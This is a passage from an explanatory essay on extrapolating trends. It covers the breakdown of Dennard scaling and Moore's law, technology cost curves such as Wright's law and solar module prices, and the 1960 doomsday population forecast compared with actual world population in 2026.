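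After ten generations, a chip of the same size would have about 1,000 times as many transistors running 32 times as fast, without producing more heat. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) points out that without this effect, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

Manufacturers didn't follow the rules exactly. Danowitz and colleagues found that processors stayed at 5 volts, the standard for electronics at the time, until transistor features were about 0.6 micrometres wide. After that, voltage fell only as the square root of feature size. The higher voltage made transistors faster but hotter. Designers also raised the clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, by breaking each instruction into more, shorter steps. Without this, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz.

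As a result, heat per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. Transistor counts and clock speeds kept to their trends during this period, but the industry was using up its spare cooling capacity.

### What broke in the mid-2000s

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To keep a chip fast as its supply voltage falls, engineers must also lower the threshold voltage at which its transistors turn on, which increases the leakage. According to figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage current by about ten in a hot chip. The electrons' thermal energy depends on temperature, so it doesn't shrink with the transistor.

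Voltage scaling reached its limit at a supply voltage of about 1 to 1.2 volts. By then, leakage made up so much of total power that lowering the voltage further would have increased the power needed for the same performance. The insulating layer under the gate was also only a few atoms thick, so current was tunnelling through it. Manufacturers addressed the tunnelling by switching to new gate materials in 2007, but voltage remained close to 1 volt.

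With voltage fixed, the same arithmetic gives a very different result:

| Quantity | Lengths and voltage both shrink by k | Only lengths shrink by k |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Speed | k | k |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 1/k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | unchanged |
| Heat per unit of area | unchanged | k² |

Heat per unit of area now doubles with every generation, and it rises by a factor of k, or about 40%, even if designers keep the clock speed constant.

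Clock speeds therefore levelled off. They had risen from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, an increase of 37% a year. At that rate they would have passed 7,000 gigahertz by 2026, but they have stayed at a few gigahertz. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows that total chip power also levelled off. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

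Engineers had expected this kind of trouble. Dennard's 1974 paper already mentioned leakage as a limit on scaling. In 1995, he and two colleagues published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004, in which they explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling and judged that leakage would stay manageable until then. They predicted the break from their understanding of transistors, and could not have done so from a chart of clock speeds.

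### Transistor counts and performance

People who buy computers want them to run programs faster, and few care how many transistors are inside. For decades, transistor count was a good proxy for speed. Moore's Intel colleague David House predicted that performance would double every 18 months.

Pollack's rule helps explain why the proxy worked. According to this rule of thumb, a single processor's performance grows as the square root of its design's complexity, and Danowitz and colleagues found that their data fit the rule closely. Doubling the number of transistors therefore makes a processor about 1.4 times as fast. Under Dennard's rules, each transistor also became 1.4 times as fast in the same generation. Together, the two gains double performance, so performance rose in proportion to transistor count. In the database, faster transistors and better designs contributed almost equally to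 performance, which supports this account.

Without the gain in clock speed, a program that runs on one core speeds up only with the square root of the transistor count. Ten doublings of the count would make it about 32 times as fast, where they would once have made it 1,000 times as fast. Single-core performance has improved somewhat more than a flat clock speed suggests, because designers kept finding ways to do more work in each clock cycle.

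Extra cores help when a program can split its work between them. But if a tenth of the work must run in sequence, the program can never run more than ten times as fast as on a single core. Graphics and AI involve huge numbers of similar calculations that can run in parallel, so transistor count has remained a better guide to performance there.

The link between transistor count and speed depended on falling voltage, and it failed when voltage stopped falling. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and it didn't require anyone to cheat. Transistor counts stayed on trend, so watching them would not have warned anyone of the failure.

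Measuring performance directly also has problems, because standard test programs are themselves proxies. One in the database, Libquantum, spends much of its time in a single loop. Compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions, became so good at optimizing that loop that scores rose 18-fold with no improvement in the hardware.

### How the forecast became a target

Making a new generation of chips requires new printing machines, chemicals and design software, which mostly come from separate companies. These suppliers need to be ready at about the same time, because one that is two years early has no customers and one that is two years late delays everyone else. A shared schedule lets them coordinate, and a well-known trend is a convenient basis for one.

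According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the industry's unofficial schedule was to quadruple the density of memory chips every three years. In the 1990s, American companies began writing formal roadmaps of what each coming generation would need, and the effort later became international. Dennard's rules gave these plans technical content. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes how the rules became a roadmap for the industry.

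To keep to the schedule, manufacturers also had to replace techniques that reached their limits. When shrinking alone no longer made transistors fast enough, they stretched the silicon crystal to help current flow. After adopting the new gate materials in 2007, they built transistors upward from the surface to save area. In the newest design, the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. Samsung introduced it in 2022, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC followed with its "2 nm" generation, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*.

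Sustaining Moore's law took more and more research. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. By their estimate, progress per researcher halved about every ten years. The cost of building a chip factory doubled about every four years.

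The steady trend in density depended on exponential growth in spending, which doesn't appear on the usual chart. Anyone extending the line was also assuming that chip sales would grow fast enough to pay for the research and factories.

### Was it a self-fulfilling prophecy?

A popular explanation is that Moore's law came true because the industry believed in it, and belief clearly had some effect on the pace. New generations of chip technology arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and about every two years later. Danowitz and colleagues attribute the faster schedule largely to Intel. The physics of transistors didn't require the change, so it looks like a decision by competing companies.

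But belief can't explain the whole trend. Component counts were already doubling every year before Moore published his forecast. Clock speed is even better evidence. The same companies wanted faster clocks, had customers who would pay for them, and designed processors such as Intel's Pentium 4 around them. Clock speeds stopped rising anyway because running transistors faster produced too much heat, while transistor counts kept growing because transistors could still be made smaller.

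Others treat the law mainly as a management tool. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of it as "the only stable ruler" for companies in a changing industry, and finds this odd given the law's record. Moore halved his predicted rate of growth after ten years. A target that people revise when they are about to miss it can still coordinate suppliers, but its survival is weaker evidence that the original forecast was right.

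A third explanation is the learning curve, in which costs fall as producers gain experience, as they have in many other technologies. Moore expected something like this when he argued that engineers could reduce defects. The learning curve fits the decades when output grew and costs fell together, but it fits less well after about 2012, when the cost of a transistor stopped falling even though manufacturers kept making more.

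Moore's law was physically able to continue for so long because transistors started out far larger than they needed to be. The lines on the first chips, in 1961, were about 25 micrometres wide, or roughly 100,000 silicon atoms. Making them a thousand times narrower allows a million times as many components in the same area, which accounts for 20 doublings. By comparison, passenger travel could become only about 30 times faster in going from the ocean liner to the speed of sound.

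This seems to be the best explanation of why the trend could run for so long. It doesn't explain why progress was so regular, which the roadmaps and growing research budgets explain much more convincingly.

### Node names, density and cost in 2026

Manufacturers name each generation of chips, or node, after a length. The smallest feature on a 130-nanometre chip was 130 nanometres across. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the lengths in the names kept shrinking after they stopped corresponding to any physical distance, and the names became marketing labels. A "3 nm" chip, for example, has no particular feature that is 3 nanometres long.

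The plans of imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most large chipmakers, show how little the names of chip generations now reflect physical sizes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the "0.3 nm" generation, planned for 2038, has neighbouring gates 39 nanometres apart and standard blocks of circuitry 50 nanometres high. In the "0.5 nm" generation, planned for two or three years earlier, the figures are 42 and 64 nanometres. Density would rise by a factor of 2.8 between the two generations if the names measured lengths, but it rises by a factor of only about 1.4 with the planned dimensions. At Moore's 1975 rate, it would at least double over the same period.

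TSMC, which made about 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, began mass production of its 2 nm generation in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Some of its next steps are small. TSMC (2026) plans a version of the 2 nm process for 2028 that fits 2 to 3% more circuitry into the same area. Its A13 process, due in 2029, will take up 6% less area than A14, due in 2028. New generations bring larger gains than these refinements, but doubling every two years requires an increase of about 41% every year. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC's A16 process has slipped to 2027.

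Growth in transistor counts increasingly comes from joining chips together in one package. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times as large as the maximum area its lithography machines can expose at once, and it plans to reach 14 times that maximum in 2028, enough for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. Transistor counts per package can therefore keep rising quickly even while density rises slowly, as they have with NVIDIA's Rubin, which joins two chips.

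The larger packages don't bring back the falling costs that Moore started from in 1965. The Stanford review shows cost per transistor following the Moore's law trend from 2004 until about 2012 and then levelling off, although its chart ends around 2016. More recent figures from Milind Shah of Google, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, show that cost stopped falling with the 28 nm generation, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012, and has stayed flat since. If each transistor costs the same, a package with twice as many costs about twice as much, and joining several chips costs more still.

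Memory has the same problem. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, has been flat for over a decade. The cells of SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, can no longer shrink, because tiny manufacturing differences between their transistors make the stored signal unreliable. Ordinary logic circuits don't have this weakness, because each stage restores the signal before passing it on.

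## Falling technology costs

Moore's law is a single famous success, so estimating a base rate for technology trends requires many less famous cases. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts covered the costs of transistors, DNA sequencing, milk, beer and industrial chemicals, among other things.

### Forecast errors across 53 technologies

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) treats the cost of every technology as the same kind of random walk with drift. At each past date, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last five yearly changes and extended that average forward. They then divided each forecast error by the technology's recent year-to-year noise, so that errors for products as different as milk and memory chips were on the same scale and could be pooled.

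The pooled errors grew with the horizon much as the random-walk formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that good and bad years come in runs. If 63% of each year's shock repeated in the next year, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly all horizons up to twenty years. Farmer and Lafond chose that percentage to fit the errors, but the cost records gave an average of only about 25%. Costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

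Their formula and estimates give the following accuracy for ten-year forecasts based on each technology's full record:

| Technology | Average fall per year | Forecast fall over ten years | Error of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVC plastic | 7% | 2-fold | factor of 1.4 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.1 |
| Transistors | 39% | 150-fold | factor of 3.2 |

Technologies that improve faster are also noisier, but the noise increases less than proportionally with the rate of improvement. The transistor forecast therefore has the largest error of the three but is still the most informative.

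Farmer and Lafond mention "several clear examples" of trends that broke, but they did not count how often this happened. They argue that breaks are too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts, whose measured errors already include the effects of breaks. Their indirect evidence is that errors shrank as they lengthened the stretch of past data they fitted from 4 to 16 years, roughly as they would if rates of improvement were constant. If the rates changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse.

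The study gives a good base rate for errors over one or two decades, but much less evidence about trends that cross several orders of magnitude. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and many of their records end around 1970. At the estimated rates, only six technologies fell in cost more than tenfold during the recorded years: transistors, DRAM, hard drives, DNA sequencing, laser diodes and solar modules. The first four fell more than a thousandfold. Most of the other 47 fell less than fivefold.

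### Solar, nuclear and coal

Cost trends differ widely between energy sources. Solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, after adjusting for inflation. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has risen two- to threefold since the world's first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend.

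Coal prices behave like those of other commodities. Farmer and Lafond report that they and collaborators examined more than a hundred minerals and found none whose price changed tenfold over a century. More efficient power plants can reduce the cost of coal-fired electricity only slightly. Fuel makes up about 40% of that cost, and a typical plant already converts a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Doubling that efficiency would be a remarkable achievement, but it would only halve the fuel cost, whereas the cost of solar modules has halved about every seven and a half years.

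### The 2013 forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of future solar module prices up to 2030, starting from the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt and assuming the 10% annual fall would continue. The forecast implies a price of 25 cents per watt in 2025, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from 5 cents to about $1.23.

Checking it requires choosing a market. Chinese manufacturers were exporting modules for 8.8 cents per watt in November 2025, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025). The price was 10.9 cents by late July 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). European prices were equivalent to about 11 US cents in PV Tech's *European PV module prices stabilise ‘at the bottom’ in October*. In the United States,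 S&P Global put the delivered price, including import duties, at 33 cents in December 2025. Adjusting roughly for US inflation gives this comparison, in cents per watt:

| Market and date | Quoted price | In 2013 dollars | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, October 2025 | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| Chinese exports, November 2025 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 25 |
| United States, December 2025 | 33 | 24 | 25 |
| Chinese exports, July 2026 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 22 |

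The American price matches the forecast almost exactly, but it reflects trade policy as well as technology. Chinese export prices are a better test, because China makes most of the world's modules. Compared with those prices, the central forecast was too high by a factor of nearly four in 2025 and nearly three in 2026. The forecast gave only about a 5% chance of a price as low as the one in November 2025. The forecast was still far more accurate than assuming no change, which would have been wrong by a factor of about 13.

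The November price may also exaggerate how far manufacturing costs had fallen. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the export price had rebounded about 30%, to 11.5 cents, as cell prices rose and the market reacted to the removal of China's export tax rebates. China's solar industry association has since published a standard cost-accounting method, which it hopes will bring prices closer to production costs.

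By contrast, a forecast for solar electricity was too low. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) extended the 1977–2009 trend for home solar systems to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. This implies about 3.5 cents in 2025, or 2.3 cents for large plants, since the paper put their cost at about two thirds of that for home systems. Large plants actually averaged 4.4 cents in 2025, unchanged from 2024, according to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*. That is about 3 cents in 2009 money. The rest of a solar installation has become cheaper more slowly than the modules, so extrapolating module prices alone would have underestimated the cost of electricity.

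### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of the cost of building aircraft. The relation now named after him states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles. As a formula,

c = a·y^(−α),

where c is the cost of a unit, y is cumulative output, and a and α are constants. The percentage saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−α). A commonly reported value is 20%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32.

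Wright's law relates cost to output, whereas the generalized form of Moore's law relates cost to time. They look the same when output grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If y = y₀·e^(rt), then

c = a·(y₀·e^(rt))^(−α) = a·y₀^(−α)·e^(−αrt).

The factors before the last exponential are constant, so cost falls exponentially at the rate αr. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates an α of 0.38 and a growth rate r of 0.318 for solar modules. Their product is 0.121, the same as the rate of decline measured directly from prices. Over the four decades of data, cumulative output grew more than 300,000-fold while the price fell about 130-fold.

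Annual output grows unevenly, but adding it up over the years evens out most of the fluctuations. By one approximation, if annual output grows by about 10% a year with random swings of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative output swings by only about 2 points. Growth this steady makes cumulative output hard to distinguish from the passage of time as a predictor of costs.

Nagy and colleagues compared six proposed laws in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, followed closely by Moore's law. The differences between laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. A formula by William Nordhaus combines time with cumulative output, but because the two grow together, the data could not show how much each contributed. The formula fitted the past well, but its errors outside the fitted range were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues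 dropped it from the final comparison.

In a test on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. Even that small lead overstates its advantage, because the test used the actual output of later years for Wright's law, which a real forecaster would have to guess. An earlier test by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law far more accurate.

Whether costs fall because of production or with the passage of time matters more for policy than for forecasting. If making more units lowers costs, a government can make a technology cheaper by subsidizing early purchases. If costs fall over time regardless, it can wait. The correlation between cost and output doesn't show which is true, because lower prices also increase sales. Lafond and colleagues cite cases in which costs fell before much production had accumulated, or kept falling exponentially when cumulative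 production did not grow exponentially.

### How connected parts could slow improvement

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) uses a model of trial and error to give one possible explanation for why costs fall as a power law of output. In the model, a product has many components, whose costs add up to its total cost. Changing one component also changes the cost of others. For example, replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt may require a different loading area. Each change affects d components, including the one the engineer set out to improve.

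1. An engineer picks a component at random and tries a new version, which gives random new costs to all d components involved.
2. The engineer keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.
3. If d is 1 and the component's cost c lies between 0 and 1, a random new cost is lower with probability c. A successful attempt saves c/2 on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c²/2. Cost then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.
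4. If d is larger, all d new costs must be low together. The probability of success is then proportional to c^d and the expected saving to c^(d+1). Cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/d).

Improvement slows because each success makes the next one less likely. When cost has halved, the chance of success has fallen to a half of what it was if d is 1, and to an eighth if d is 3. Doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 50% when d is 1, by 21% when d is 3 and by 7% when d is 10. The total number of components doesn't affect these percentages.

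The full exponent is 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. Deriving Wright's law also requires assuming that attempts at improvement are proportional to cumulative output.

In real products, some components affect more parts than others, which creates bottlenecks. The component that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the total cost. If several components are equally hard to improve, their separate advances average out and the cost falls steadily. If a single component is the hardest, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly.

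McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that engineers do better than random search because they learn from earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this kind omit the exchange between science and technology.

### Does complexity explain solar and nuclear?

The model might apply to energy technologies. A solar module is a small factory product with few parts, while a change to one system in a reactor can affect many others. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing such ideas by counting connections in engineers' tables of which parts affect which, and comparing the counts with historical learning rates. They did not carry out the test, and the difficulty of measuring γ separately would complicate it.

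The model also can't reproduce the rise in nuclear power's cost, because engineers in it accept only changes that save money. Great complexity could explain why nuclear power failed to get cheaper, but not why it became two to three times as expensive. Part of the increase may have paid for added safety, which Farmer and Lafond mention as a difficulty in comparing nuclear costs over time.

A lack of experience doesn't explain why reactor costs failed to fall, either. The world has built several hundred reactors, which is about nine doublings from the first. At a learning rate of 20%, that would have cut the cost by more than 85%.

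Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, emphasize whether work takes place in a factory or on site. A factory improvement lowers the cost of every later module, wherever it is installed. On-site construction depends on local workers, suppliers and permits, so each region may have to relearn much of it. Atouife and Jenkins cite evidence that South Korea achieved local learning with nuclear power. South Korean reactors are complex too, which counts against complexity as the whole explanation.

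### Learning rates that change

Wright's law is useful for long forecasts only if the learning rate stays the same. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a technology with a 15% learning rate costs 20% of its original price, and one with a 25% rate costs less than 6%.

Cost trends sometimes change. Construction costs for American coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Higher material costs pushed solar module prices above their trend in the 2000s. Lafond and colleagues found that their best estimate of how long shocks persist depended on the forecast horizon and the length of the record they fitted, which they took as a sign that the process was not entirely stable.

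Worldwide solar capacity has grown from roughly 140 gigawatts at the end of 2013 to more than 2,300, or about four doublings. More than 500 gigawatts were added in 2025 alone, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*. At the earlier learning rate of 23%, the price should have fallen from 82 cents to about 28 cents in 2013 dollars. Chinese export prices of 6 to 8 cents imply a learning rate of more than 40%, although thin profits may account for some of the fall.

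The design model allows for such shifts because the exponent changes when engineers redesign a product so that fewer parts depend on each other. Nobody seems to have shown that this happened with solar modules.

### Why expert forecasts for solar were too high

Experts have generally expected solar power to spread slowly because its output is intermittent and storage is costly. Under Wright's law, a forecast of low panel production leads to a forecast of high cost. Farmer and Lafond cite an International Energy Agency scenario, meant to be favourable to renewables, in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050.

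But underestimated growth can't fully explain why the price of solar fell faster than its trend, because output grew more slowly than its trend. Cumulative solar capacity has grown by about 26% a year since 2013, well below the 37% in Lafond and colleagues' data. Farmer and Lafond's simple extrapolation had solar reaching 20% of world energy use by 2027, but solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 2025.

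*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgments with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. Both the experts and the trend methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, but the trend methods had the advantage of tested error ranges. Farmer and Lafond noted that their own range for the cost of solar modules made individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity look narrow.

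Experts made the opposite mistake with nuclear power, and for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Pessimism about new technology can't explain both errors. Farmer and Lafond suggest vested interests, herding and reliance on the same information, any of which can push forecasts in either direction.

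## World population growth and the 2026 forecast

The estimates of world population available in 1960 fitted a simple curve over about two thousand years, a far longer record than any of the cost trends had. The people who found the curve also proposed a mechanism for it. The curve predicted population well for about three decades after they published it, but its value for mid-2026 is 58 times the actual population.

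Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and Heinz von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Their curve becomes infinite late in 2026, and the paper's full title gives the day as Friday 13 November. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

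### A curve that becomes infinite

The formula is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where N is the population and t is the year. The best fit had t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

This is a power law in the time remaining before t₀. Because k is close to 1, halving the remaining time roughly doubles the population, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the first doubling would take about 33 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8. Infinitely many doublings fit before the end of 2026. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. An exponential, by contrast, doubles at equal intervals and never becomes infinite.

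Von Foerster and colleagues argued that they were hardly extrapolating at all, because in 1960 the predicted date of 2026 lay only 4% beyond their last data point. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same formula and the evidence of his own time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

That percentage is misleading because it is based on calendar years counted from the birth of Christ. The formula depends on the remaining time, which is plotted on the logarithmic horizontal axis of the paper's own graph. Over the whole period of the data, the remaining time fell from 2,027 years to 69, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Between 1958 and mid-2026 it fell by another 2.3 orders of magnitude, and t₀ is infinitely far along the axis.

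"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also includes a playful backward extrapolation, in which the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The paper notes that the formula assumes people can communicate with one another, which loses its meaning so far back.

### The forecast against the record

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 figures, in billions of people at mid-year. The UN figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections.

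| Year | Formula | United Nations | Formula divided by UN figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.89 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.89 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.96 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 |

One day before t₀, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each. The paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

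The formula's population estimates, though, were too low until about 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday, and too high after that. An ordinary exponential would have been less accurate at first but far more accurate later. Continuing the average growth rate of the 1950s from 1960 onward gives 10.6 billion people in 2026, about a quarter too high.

Accounts of when the trend broke differ by decades. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing divergence from the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, dates the end of hyperbolic growth to 2000.

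The earliest of these dates is the most useful, because the growth rate changed long before the total looked wrong. Under the formula, growth should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3.8% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, was below the formula's rate by the late 1970s, and was about 1.3% in 2000. The population was above the curve when its growth fell below the formula's rate, so the curve took almost twenty years to catch up.

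Yakovenko's later date comes partly from how he plots the data. He refitted the curve to modern estimates, which moved t₀ to 2030. He then plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line under hyperbolic growth. All large populations lie close to zero on this plot, so large errors there look small. His curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, over a third too many.

His analysis of the earlier data is more damaging to the 1960 paper. The modern estimates follow this hyperbola only from about 1700, when the population was about 580 million. Before that, population followed a much slower curve, which gives about 190 million people in the year 1, twice as many as the 1960 formula. The trend held for about three centuries, while the population grew by one order of magnitude. Yakovenko attributes the shift to faster growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

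### The exchange in *Science*

Demographers objected at once. Some pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which excerpts an article from *Science*. Two years later the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

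Von Foerster defended the paper in several replies without admitting to any joke. His archives show that he once wrote a withering rebuttal to a joke letter and had to revise it hurriedly before publication (MacEachern 2026, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*).

Dorn's prediction was wrong too. Umpleby lists two later checks from *Science* in *Papers on World Population*. In July 1975 James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and found the population still near the curve or above it. Umpleby's own 1987 check was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Both were right about the total population, but its lead over the curve peaked in about 1975 and had been shrinking for a decade by 1987.

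### Why more people meant faster growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces an S-shaped curve that levels off. That curve fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. They reasoned that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population should be better at overcoming natural hazards and should grow faster per person.

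In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave this idea a more precise form in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His basic model has two links, one from people to technology and one from technology back to people:

1. Land is fixed. Output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1, so adding people without improving technology lowers output per person.
2. Whenever output per person rises above subsistence, population grows until it falls back. Population therefore depends on technology, with N proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
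3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at a rate of g·N per year, where g is a constant.
4. Combining the second and third steps, population grows at a rate of g·N/(1−α), so that dN/dt = N²/C, where C = (1−α)/g.
5. It follows that 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date, and on that date N is infinite.

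The third step makes growth hyperbolic rather than exponential. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population size, population would grow at a constant rate too. Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that bacteria with unlimited food grow this way because they can't invent improvements.

Kremer also tested whether more people produce more inventions. If they do, the largest region should have advanced fastest after rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. By 1500 the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. This is better evidence than another fit to the world total, although there were only a few regions and they also differed in crops and animals.

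The same kind of curve fits world economic output from the year 1 to 1973, but it failed even sooner as a forecast. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) calculates that output would have become infinite on 23 July 2005 if it had kept following this curve.

### The demographic transition

Kremer's second step stopped holding during the demographic transition, in which countries move from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, so the population grows faster. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now.

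Several changes plausibly reduced the number of births. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. Schooling makes each child more expensive, and women with more education and better-paid work give up more income to raise another. Contraception makes it easier to act on these preferences. Researchers still disagree about how much each mattered. Together, these changes stopped population from rising in step with output, so further growth in output mostly made people richer instead of more numerous. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

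The first half of the transition also helps explain why the forecast looked so good in 1975. World population grew unusually fast in the 1950s and 1960s because death rates had dropped quickly in countries where birth rates were still high. This could happen only once, since death rates can't keep falling indefinitely. The population was ahead of the forecast curve largely because of the transition, which would soon take it below the curve. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by Slashdot, calls the episode a lesson in "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

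Kremer added the demographic transition to a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with it among the rich. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that the original loop could restart in another form if AI let people turn money into researchers, because research growth would then no longer depend on births.

Fitting a new curve to the slowdown has not worked well so far. Yakovenko's modified hyperbola peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. The UN's figure for 2026 is already slightly higher, and the population is still growing by about 70 million a year. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but the difference is too small to account for the gap. The UN, which projects births and deaths separately, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

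### What people could have known in 1960

The formula could not keep matching world population growth past 2007. The highest birth rates for whole countries were about 50 a year per thousand people, so a population could grow by only about 5% a year even if nobody died, and the formula's growth rate passes 5% in that year. The objection about nine-month pregnancies rules out the formula only from 2025, when its doubling time drops below nine months.

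Better evidence came from individual countries. French birth rates had been falling since around 1800, and by the 1930s several countries in western Europe had too few births to replace their populations. Japan's birth rate halved between 1947 and 1957, so the decline wasn't confined to the West. These declines didn't show in the world total because most people lived in countries where birth rates were still high. But births had risen again in many rich countries after the Second World War, and in 1960 nobody could be sure how long the baby boom would last.

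The American demographer Warren Thompson had described the pattern in 1929, when he grouped countries by how far their birth and death rates had fallen. Frank Notestein developed it into a general theory in 1945 and expected the pattern to spread around the world. But he projected a world population of only 3.3 billion in 2000, a little over half the actual number and much less accurate than the doomsday formula's figure for that year. He was right about the mechanism but badly underestimated how far death rates would fall before birth rates followed.

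The United Nations did better in 1958, two years before the doomsday paper. Its central projection for 2000 was about 6.3 billion, within a few percent of the actual figure. The UN projected births and deaths region by region and stated its assumptions about when birth rates would start to fall.

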